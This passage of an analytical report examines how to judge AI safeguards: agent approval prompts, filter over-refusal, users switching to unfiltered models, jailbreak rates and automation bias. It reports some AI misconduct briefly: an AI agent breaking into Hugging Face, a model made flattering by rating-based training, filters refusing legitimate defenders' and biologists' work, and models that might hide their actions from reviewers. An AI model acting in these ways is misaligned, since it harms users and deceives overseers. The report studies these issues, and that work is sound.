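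People in another experiment judged requests from an assistant that handled email, travel and money. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people from outside the software industry a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. The share of bad requests may explain much of the difference between the studies:

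| Experiment | Share of requests that people should refuse | Share of those they refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session, often after dozens of harmless ones | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving each action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, clearest prompt | 50% | 76% |

The participants and the dangers also differed, so the pattern is only suggestive. But it fits earlier research on alarms, in which people responded more often when more of the alarms were true. A developer's situation at work is much more like that of Anthropic's testers, with long runs of harmless requests, so the 76% figure for the clearest prompt would probably fall there. People who saw that prompt also refused 14% of legitimate requests. At that rate, if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, they would refuse about 140 harmless requests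 for every dangerous one they saw.

Yan also tested an automatic check that refers risky actions to the user instead of blocking them. A model let eight of the 18 actions through and referred ten, including all seven that went too far. Users approved those seven 46% of the time, so only 54% were blocked even though the model had flagged them all. Blocking all ten referred actions would have stopped the seven that went too far, but also three of the 11 that the task required.

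Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. The seven actions included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which some people might welcome. No real money or messages were at stake either. But the result shows that how well a check protects users depends heavily on what happens after it flags an action. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to finish the task and asks the user only if it can't find one.

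A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, yet felt just as much in control as the other groups. Yan could not tell why they approved more, but they may have felt that they had already taken precautions.

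Automatic checks can improve too. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares automatic approvers on pairs of tasks with the same request and command, one dangerous and one harmless. Approvers that read only the text blocked both tasks. Using the command's predicted effects reduced harm but not needless blocks. Using its observed effects reduced harm and needless blocks. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where an agent's files came from, and it detected 89% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions, the share of attacks that succeeded against one agent fell from 43% to 5%.

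### Asking people less often

A sandbox can reduce the number of approval decisions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own setup, in which Codex works freely inside a sandbox and needs approval to go beyond it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. With manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

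Three questions in 10,000 actions is few enough for a person to consider each one properly, but users then depend on the sandbox and the check to protect them from almost every other action. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.

Many developers want to make some decisions themselves. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. A manager at Garner Health, another company in Vorwerck's account, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

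It is uncertain how well people would review those few decisions. Tiredness can't fully explain why people approve dangerous commands, because Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of them even early in a session. A developer who sees one prompt a day, about a system they are responsible for, might read it much more carefully. To find out, a company would have to plant a few harmless test prompts among those rare requests and count how many its developers refuse.

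## How should an AI safety measure be judged when users can go elsewhere?

Users who find a safety filter too strict, such as one that blocks help with cyberattacks, can switch to another model, perhaps one with no filter. To judge the filter fairly, evaluators have to count the harm those users do elsewhere as well as the harm it prevents.

### What safeguards cost users

The most visible drawback of a safety measure is the refusal of harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". A safety-trained model may reject this question about stopping a computer program because it resembles a violent request.

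The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biological research, argues that refusal rates alone rank models in the wrong order. It includes a separate set of 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse.

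Refusals can affect some users far more than others. Most users of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, rarely encountered its safety filters, but biologists could get almost no help with biology from the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. A filter passed them to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data in which more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions.

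The filters caused most of this, since the model itself rarely refused harmless requests in Anthropic's standard safety tests. That made the problem easier to fix. The company rewrote the rules the biology filter learns from and in August reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. After that change, the filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional drug researchers gained little. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds that with the next version, Fable 5.1, some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

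Filters also use computing power. Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers", small models that screen conversations for help with weapons, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. Like Claude Code's auto mode, it works in two stages, but its first stage reads the main model's internal activity and uses very little computing power.

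The new system used less than a fortieth of the computing of an intermediate design, which had used about 50% more than the original classifiers. If the figures from the two papers can be combined, the computing overhead fell from about 24% to about 1%. Protection also improved. In more than 1,700 hours, testers found no single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight dangerous questions they had to ask.

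Safeguards can delay both AI developers and their users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a large training run that the company paused after setting new safety and security requirements and restarted on August 28, 2026. Notebookcheck reports that the checks on GPT-6 Astra sometimes mistake harmless work for misuse and slow it down, pause it or end it. People using ChatGPT or Codex can review the flagged action and continue, but a program that calls the model directly stops. OpenAI concedes that this is more friction than it wants. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI says it expects its checks on direct access to affect only a small portion of traffic, though they could still affect a large portion of a security firm's work.

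Developers weigh these drawbacks against one another. Anthropic says that without its very broad biology filter, it would have had to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months. It also limits its Mythos models to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, which withholds some capability from other users.

### Counting the people who leave

Suppose a share *d* of users leave because of a safeguard. The expected harm per user is then

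expected harm = (1 − *d*) × risk with the safeguard + *d* × risk elsewhere

Suppose a strict safeguard reduces risk to 1 unit per user but drives away 20% of users, while a mild one reduces risk to 3 units and drives away 2%. If users who leave face a risk of 15 units elsewhere, the expected harm per user is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.8 units with the strict safeguard and 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 15 = 3.24 with the mild one. The mild safeguard therefore protects users better, but the strict one would do so if it drove away fewer than 16% of them. This is the same break-even rule as before, applied to users who leave instead of users who ignore the safeguard.

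The formula treats all users as equally dangerous, but someone planning an attack has more reason to leave a strict service than someone writing a cover letter. As with seat belts, the share of potential harm from users who leave matters more than their share of all users, and it may be much larger.

| Assumption | Strict safeguard | Mild safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers are typical users | 3.8 | 3.24 |
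| Leavers carry 60% of the danger (strict) or 30% (mild) | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Leavers carry 35% of the danger (strict) or 30% (mild) | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Leavers are typical, but the risk elsewhere is 5 | 1.8 | 3.04 |
| Leavers are typical, but the risk elsewhere is 2 | 1.2 | 2.98 |

Both safeguards do much worse in the second and third rows because the most dangerous users escape them. But users who would leave under either safeguard don't affect the choice between the two. If these users account for 30% of the danger, for example, they add 4.5 units of harm to both columns. The choice depends on the users whom only the strict safeguard drives away, and the strict safeguard is better if those users account for less than 10% of the danger.

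A determined attacker will probably leave a service with even a mild filter, and the additional people who leave because of a strict one may mostly be biologists and security engineers with legitimate work to do. If so, counting departing users makes the strict filter look worse than it is. Those biologists and engineers do lose a benefit, but that loss should be counted separately from the harm.

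The comparison should also leave out harm that the safeguard could not have affected. This includes harm by people who were already running an unfiltered model at home, since a new filter on a commercial model did not cause them to leave, and attacks that people could have carried out with a textbook and would have carried out whichever model they used.

The risk from users switching to other models depends on those models' safeguards, which vary widely in strength. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured the cost of getting four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, but the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for under $300. Safeguards can be removed entirely from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The House Homeland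 Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China estimated that doing this to one powerful Chinese model would take a few thousand dollars of computing.

When users leave a commercial service, its developer also loses the ability to see what they do. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that the developer of a hosted model can see who is using it and for what, and can restrict or withdraw it. Even a request that a filter refuses may alert the developer to a possible attacker, but the developer gets no such warning once the attacker is running a downloaded model.

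### How much should the alignment tax matter?

The argument for a low alignment tax is that a high one drives customers to developers with weaker safeguards, who then gain the money and influence to shape how AI develops. The strength of this argument depends on how many customers leave because of safeguards rather than price or quality.

The argument usually treats the tax as a fixed percentage, but the tax can change as models become more capable. Some technical problems have a lasting solution, such as correcting errors in a noisy signal, which engineers can now do with little overhead. Others, like computer security, need continuing work because attackers adapt. The highest tax a developer faces may matter more than the average, since the developer will be most tempted to skip a safeguard when the tax is highest, and a short lapse could be enough for a disaster.

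Anthropic's filters have features of both kinds of problem. Between 2025 and early 2026, the burden they imposed fell so far that the problem looked nearly solved. Then Fable 5 arrived with more dangerous biological abilities, and the company went back to blocking nearly everything in biology. Two months later it had removed most of the unnecessary fallbacks. A measurement of the burden in any one month could therefore have been misleading.

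Developers could also concentrate expensive protection on the few tasks that might cause a catastrophe. This might include repeated review by other models, or using a slower model that has been tested much more. If 0.1% of an AI system's actions get checks that make them 100 times as expensive, the whole system costs only about 10% more, so a competitor without the checks could not undercut its price by much.

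Concentrating demanding checks on the critical 0.1% of cases works best where one organization controls the whole process. An AI company could require such checks before an agent changes the training of the company's next model, and the agent can't switch to another provider. Customers can, and this approach gives the few who face the checks most of the reason to leave. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered its filters, but the users who did trigger them were often specialists whose main work was in the blocked fields. The method used to identify the critical 0.1% will also miss some cases and wrongly flag others.

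Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* questions how often the burden of safety measures decides what developers do, but describes two situations in which it matters a great deal. In one, a developer takes the risks seriously but has to hurry because a less careful rival is close behind. In the other, a developer cares less but will make concessions up to some limit, for instance because valued employees threaten to quit. Both have something like a limit on the burden they will accept for safety, and less burdensome safeguards provide more protection within that limit.

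The budget model fails when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or outside assessors whose beliefs about safety differ. The developer then has a reason to choose whatever satisfies them, which may not be what prevents the most harm per dollar. It may choose a measure that outsiders can understand and check over a better and cheaper one. Redwood Research expects both this situation and the one the budget model describes to arise. It suggests that when the pressure comes from outside, people who want safer AI should ask which demands are politically feasible.

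One of Fable 5's safeguards shows how little the measured loss of performance can matter. At launch, Anthropic quietly made the model less effective at helping people develop competing frontier models. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Measured by lost performance, the alignment tax was close to zero. But the restriction was invisible, so any customer in the field might wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. Willison noted the next day that Anthropic had apologized after an outcry and promised to make the restriction visible.

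### Closing the exits

Rules that bind every developer offer a different answer to the competitiveness argument, because they can make a strict safeguard worthwhile even if just as many users leave. If all models must have adequate safeguards, switching from one to another does much less harm. In the worked example, reducing the risk elsewhere from 15 to 5 lowers the strict safeguard's expected harm to 1.8, compared with 3.04 for the mild one, even though 20% of users still leave.

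FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards consists entirely of defenses that leading developers already run. That weakens the objection that the standard is impractical, but doesn't settle who would enforce it or against whom.

Open-weight models are the hardest alternative to take away from users. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that both the American and the Chinese governments have signaled plans to restrict them. The American plan would probably add some Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, and Beijing was considering export restrictions. But a government can't recall files that people have already copied. New rules could stop future releases, and the models already in circulation would gradually become less useful to attackers relative to newer systems, but they would remain as dangerous as they are now.

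### Has anyone measured people leaving?

The clearest case of a safeguard driving someone away comes from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After an AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026, the company's security team wanted to use an AI model to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the first commercial models it tried blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own machines.

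The safeguard caused this switch, but the user who switched was a defender, so the switch did not make an attack more likely. It also had a security benefit, since the stolen passwords in the log never left the company's systems. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and it advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

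A user who is refused can turn to another model for one task and remain a customer of the first provider. Hugging Face, for example, may not have stopped using commercial models. OpenAI soon gave the company access through a program for trusted users, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters report.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, described a second case in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused when Ng's team asked them to check the security of its software. These are good first-hand accounts, but they can't show how common such switches are.

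Other accounts come less directly from users. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests among different models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safety interventions. Perla presumably hears many complaints, but his company also sells a way to switch models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that more than 40 companies and other organizations formed an alliance for open security tools after the Hugging Face incident. The alliance is evidence of frustration, but its members may still use closed models heavily. The Washington Examiner's *The ‘dangerous’ AI models are the ones saving us*, an opinion piece, asserts that coders are "increasingly ditching" leading models for open ones without guardrails, citing the Hugging Face breach as its example.

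Usage data show a large movement towards open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) uses figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch models. Closed models processed roughly 80% of the text there between May and September 2025. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories processed only 23%. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the first covers all closed models and the second covers only those of four companies, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

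Safeguards may have had little to do with the shift to open models. In the 2025 data, closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens (fragments of text) and open models cost $0.23, while reaching about 90% of the closed models' performance. Use of the American laboratories' models also kept rising in absolute terms, so much of the shift came from new work going to open models rather than old work leaving closed ones. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, so their behavior is a poor guide to that of other users.

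In their November 2026 report, the House committees attribute American companies' adoption of Chinese open-weight models to cost, customization and near-frontier performance, drawing on evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Mark Montgomery, a security expert quoted in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), expects companies to ignore safety in pursuit of a lower price. If he is right, safety would be a weak reason for companies to stay with American models, but it would not follow that safeguards make them leave.

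Restrictions came up earlier in the investigation, when the House Select Committee on China warned in July, in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, that companies and cyber defenders should not have to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and Chinese ones. But the warning groups price with restrictions, so it doesn't show how many companies left over each. The November report also found that much use of Chinese models is hard to track.

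Counts of models with their safeguards removed are larger but harder to interpret. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 such models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on an ordinary computer. It also found 1,643 applications built to work with them and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

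In late 2025, a tool called Heretic let people remove a model's safeguards with a single command, and output of these modified models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. But new applications had begun to surge months earlier, when the models became easy to install through a popular service called Ollama. Convenience seems to have mattered more to the builders than the supply of models. These counts don't distinguish builders who left a safeguarded service from those who never used one, and they don't measure how many people use the applications.

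The closest thing to a base rate for switching providers comes from model retirements, which have nothing to do with safeguards. When a provider retires a model, every application that uses it has to change something, so it is a natural time to try a competitor. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that only 7% of open-source applications that reacted after the retirement changed provider, as did 13% of those that moved in advance. Developers whose applications had broken were no more likely to switch.

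Both figures are below the 16% at which the strict safeguard loses in the worked example. The comparison is only suggestive, because the example's numbers are invented and the two situations differ. A retired model's replacement may work just as well as the original, so a blocked biologist has a much stronger reason to leave. Still, the study suggests that one annoyance is often not enough to make people change provider, so anyone who predicts a mass departure should have evidence for it.

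Safeguards certainly cause displacement, but nobody has published a measured value of *d* for a tightened AI safeguard, so claims about its scale are assertions. A developer could estimate *d* by comparing how much similar customers use its models before and after a change that affects only some of them. Anthropic's August update, for example, relaxed the biology filter and left other fields alone.

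### Why some dangers need a minimum strength

A catastrophic risk changes the calculation in two ways. First, other models may lack the dangerous capability. Anthropic defended its strict biology filter by arguing that Fable 5 could give a malicious person capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is right, users who leave get a less dangerous model, so the risk elsewhere is low even if that model has no safeguards.

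If the risk elsewhere in the worked example is 2, the strict safeguard leaves an expected harm of 1.2 and the mild one 2.98. Even if every user abandoned the strict safeguard, the harm would rise only to 2, still less than under the mild one. Whenever the risk elsewhere is lower than the risk under the mild safeguard, the strict one leaves less expected harm at any level of uptake. So regardless of uptake, a developer's safeguards should at least be strong enough that its model is no more useful to an attacker than the alternatives.

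Second, an attacker may need to succeed only once. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that an attempt to get help with chemical weapons breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If an attacker could make 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 76% for Astra and nearly 100% for Neon.

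Real attempts aren't independent, developers can ban suspicious accounts, and getting a useful answer is far from having a working weapon. But the calculation shows why a safeguard that performs well on average may offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. High uptake among harmless users doesn't make up for this.

A minimum strength for a safety measure is harder to justify where equally capable models are freely available, as they may now be in cybersecurity. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees say Mythos Preview had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Attackers can use the open model, while a commercial model may refuse requests from defenders who rely on it. Lukasz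 Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that this puts defenders at a disadvantage that will grow as open models improve.

The claim that a capability exists nowhere else can therefore become false within months. In biology, the claim also comes from Anthropic itself, which has commercial reasons to describe its model as uniquely capable. Outside testers would need to check the claim regularly against the best open models. If those models caught up, a strict filter on one company's model would prevent much less harm, and the main reason to keep it would be to slow down people who don't know about the alternatives.

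Developers can make strict minimum safeguards less burdensome for trusted users without relaxing them for everyone else. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by Reuters, argued after the Hugging Face incident that American companies should control who gets which capabilities instead of giving everyone the same refusals. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face, and Anthropic has a program that gives verified life scientists more permissive biology safeguards. Such programs remove a major reason for legitimate specialists to leave, but they also let an attacker get past the strictest filter by posing as a scientist or stealing a scientist's account.

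## When is low use right, and when does high use mislead?

The most serious objection to judging safety measures by their use is that relying on a measure can lead people to make mistakes. A weak measure does little harm if everyone ignores it, but it can leave people worse off than having none if everyone trusts it.

Suppose a decision aid gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong. An obedient team follows 90% of both the right and the wrong advice. A selective team follows 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice.

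| | Obedient team | Selective team |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong advice followed | 18 | 4 |
| Adherence | 90% | 68% |
| Net benefit, if wrong advice does as much harm as right advice does good | 54 | 60 |

The selective team benefits more from the aid, though it follows the advice much less often. If wrong advice does twice as much harm as right advice does good, that team's lead grows from 6 to 20.

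Evaluators can answer this objection by scoring people's responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses a definition of "appropriate reliance" that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. It is hard to find out which advice was wrong, but a software fault in one American county made that possible.

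### A faulty score for child welfare

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool labeled the investigation mandatory, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

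The county later discovered that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zero, so the tool could miss parts of a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. Screeners sent 66% of the cases labeled "mandatory" on for investigation, but only 57% of the cases given that label by mistake.

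The pattern was clearer when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Among those investigated, the county offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others.

The screeners had information that the tool lacked. They knew what the caller had said, and they could look up the family's records, which were still correct in the county's system. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that screeners hired later might depend more on the score.

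Screeners could depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones without noticing the fault, because anyone who gave some weight to both the score and the call would do so. But they were not simply ignoring the tool. Of the cases that qualified as mandatory on the corrected scores, they investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards.

This is good evidence that low adherence can be right, but it doesn't show that the screeners caught most of the errors. They still investigated more than half of the families wrongly labeled mandatory. Many of the scoring errors were small, and the corrected score is only a prediction.

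People also overrule aids that are better than they are. In-Mind cites a study of lung cancer diagnosis from CT scans in which experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI system was right 80% of the time. A radiologist looking at the same scan as the AI has less reason to overrule it than a screener who has just spoken to the caller. Low use is more likely to be right when people have relevant information the aid lacks, as the car parts buyers did about new products.

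### Following advice that is wrong

An aid can also replace the checking that people used to do. Suppose staff catch half of all mistakes on their own and then get an aid that catches 40%. If they keep checking as carefully as before, and the aid misses mistakes independently of them, together they catch 70%. If they stop checking, only 40% are caught, which is worse than without the aid, even though everyone uses it.

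Researchers at Ohio State University tested how misleading predictions affect people who can do a task unaided. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to each review ten past intensive-care cases and rate their concern for the patients. Participants worked without AI, with a prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both.

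AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI. A drop of 100% means that they no longer distinguished them, and a larger drop means that they worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

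The misleading predictions did harm even in cases that nurses handled easily on their own. The notes barely helped. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed any effect of the notes, even when the data did not support the prediction.

An average would hide this problem. At the midpoint of each range, an AI that gave its best predictions nine times in ten and its worst once in ten would improve performance by about 43% on average. A hospital might reasonably accept that trade, but it should know that one patient in ten would get much worse judgment than from nurses working alone. The researchers therefore recommend testing people with strong, mediocre and poor predictions and reporting each result separately. Most of their participants were students, so experienced nurses might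 have resisted the bad predictions better.

Training in the limits of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free suggestions.

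About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so usage figures would have shown no difference between the groups. If the planted errors did no harm in the three cases without them, the gap between the groups was about twice as large in the affected cases as it was overall. Every doctor could consult ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

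When people have learned to trust an aid, its later mistakes can be more dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict how many cancers radiologists would miss with a real one.

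Making people more suspicious of AI advice is only a partial fix, because they may reject good advice too. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) scores resistance to bad advice and acceptance of good advice separately. In a dermatology task, participants kept 85% of their correct first answers when the AI was wrong, but switched from a wrong first answer to the AI's correct one only 10% of the time. In an art task, the people who did best with misleading advice tended to do worse with good advice, so much of their resistance may have been a general reluctance to take advice rather than skill at spotting errors.

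To measure responses to AI advice, researchers need to know what people would have done without it. In one method, described in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), researchers record a person's decision before showing the AI's recommendation and count only the cases where the two disagree, because someone who already agreed with the AI has not relied on it. They then calculate how often people switch when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

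### Do better aids make people careless?

The more accurate an aid is, the less reason people have to check it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who can either accept an AI's assessment of a candidate or check it. Checking always gives the right answer but takes effort, so the recruiter checks only when the assessment leaves enough doubt.

Suppose half the candidates are good, and avoiding the effort of a check is worth a tenth as much as a correct decision. In the model, with an AI that is right 75% of the time, the recruiter skips the check for 20% of candidates and gets 1% of all decisions wrong. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the recruiter skips the check for 51% and gets 1.6% wrong. The better AI leads to more mistakes because the recruiter checks much less often, though a perfect AI would lead to none.

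Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge candidates' mathematical ability from their résumés. Recruiters with an 85% accurate AI followed its advice more often and spent less time on each candidate than recruiters with a 75% accurate one. They also did worse on a score that combined accuracy with confidence. The difference on the interview decision alone could be due to chance.

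The experiment only weakly supports giving people a worse aid. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one. They would have done best by accepting every recommendation from the better AI. Under the model's assumptions, a person who makes an effort will be right, but these recruiters were less accurate on their own than either AI. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate.

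Besides comparing the two groups of recruiters, evaluators should therefore measure the accuracy of people alone and of the aid alone. If the aid alone does better than people using it, more effort from those people may not help.

### Taking more risk

People may respond to protection by behaving more dangerously, which economists and psychologists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety features required in American cars had not reduced road deaths overall, because better-protected drivers took more risks and endangered pedestrians.

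Later evidence on risk compensation is mixed. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that American seat-belt laws had reduced deaths, with no significant sign that drivers had become more careless. A review by Hedlund in 2000, summarized in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), concluded that people compensate in some settings and not in others, depending on how visible the measure is, how much effect they think it has, whether they have a motive to change their behavior and how much control they have.

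Automatic checks on coding agents seem to meet all four conditions. A developer can see that the check is on, may believe it prevents accidents, wants to save time and can decide to leave the agent running overnight. A filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen is much less likely to change ordinary users' behavior, because most never encounter it and have nothing to gain from acting differently.

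Suppose an automatic check reduces serious accidents from four to one per 10,000 tasks. If people then give agents four times as many tasks, the number of accidents stays the same, although people get four times as much work done. If the new tasks are riskier, accidents could increase. A developer should therefore report total accidents and the kinds of task people delegate, as well as the accident rate per task.

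Competition can lead AI developers to compensate in the same way. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which developers trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough makes a system less risky at any given level of performance. But it also lets a developer build a more capable system at the same risk as before, and competition with rivals gives the developer a reason to do so. The added risk from higher performance can cancel the whole safety benefit. Total risk can even rise, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

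The model also implies that small safety improvements may help most when developers care least about safety. Those developers have already pushed performance as far as is practical, so they can't easily turn extra safety into more performance. More careful developers have held back, and a small improvement may encourage them to go further. Anthropic's broad biology filter, which let the company launch Fable 5 sooner, may hint at this effect, though launching sooner doesn't necessarily mean taking more risk.

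Other work suggests that the distance between rivals affects how safely they develop AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Helping them catch up may not solve the problem. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidies that narrow the gap between developers' capabilities encourage them to cut corners on safety if safety greatly reduces performance.

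Rules can limit this kind of compensation, depending on whom they bind. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that minimum safety levels increase investment in safety in its model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak rules can backfire if they apply only to companies that adapt an AI system for particular uses. In its model, suitable rules for both those companies and the system's original developer improve safety and performance.

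None of this work measures how much real developers compensate. Doing so would require tracking the risk and performance of successive systems after a safety improvement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends measuring trade-offs between safety and performance in settings as close as possible to real deployment. Those measurements would show whether a developer had kept the extra safety or traded it for a more capable system.

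### When use becomes a target

A company that rewards designers for high acceptance rates encourages them to raise acceptance in whatever way is easiest. One way is to make acceptance the default, as in the ibuprofen alert that removed the drug unless the clinician chose to keep it.

Flattery can also raise approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too agreeable. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. Before the release, the small number of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it.

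Designers can also raise acceptance by hiding an aid's uncertainty. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations, 80 with high confidence and 20 with low confidence. Two of the high-confidence recommendations and eight of the low-confidence ones are wrong. If the screen doesn't show confidence and users accept everything, acceptance is 100% and users act on ten mistakes. If the screen marks the low-confidence recommendations and users check those and reject the eight wrong ones, acceptance falls to 92% and users act on two mistakes. A manager who looked only at acceptance would prefer the version that hides the uncertainty.

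When an AI doesn't express doubt, users may not supply it themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants suspended judgment somewhat more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

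Adding explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice as well as correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants who saw the more detailed version followed correct advice 77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%, and wrong advice 64.6% of the time, up from 56.2%. Overall adherence rose from about 65% to 74%. The detailed version would have been worse if following wrong advice did more than about 3.4 times as much harm as following correct advice did good.

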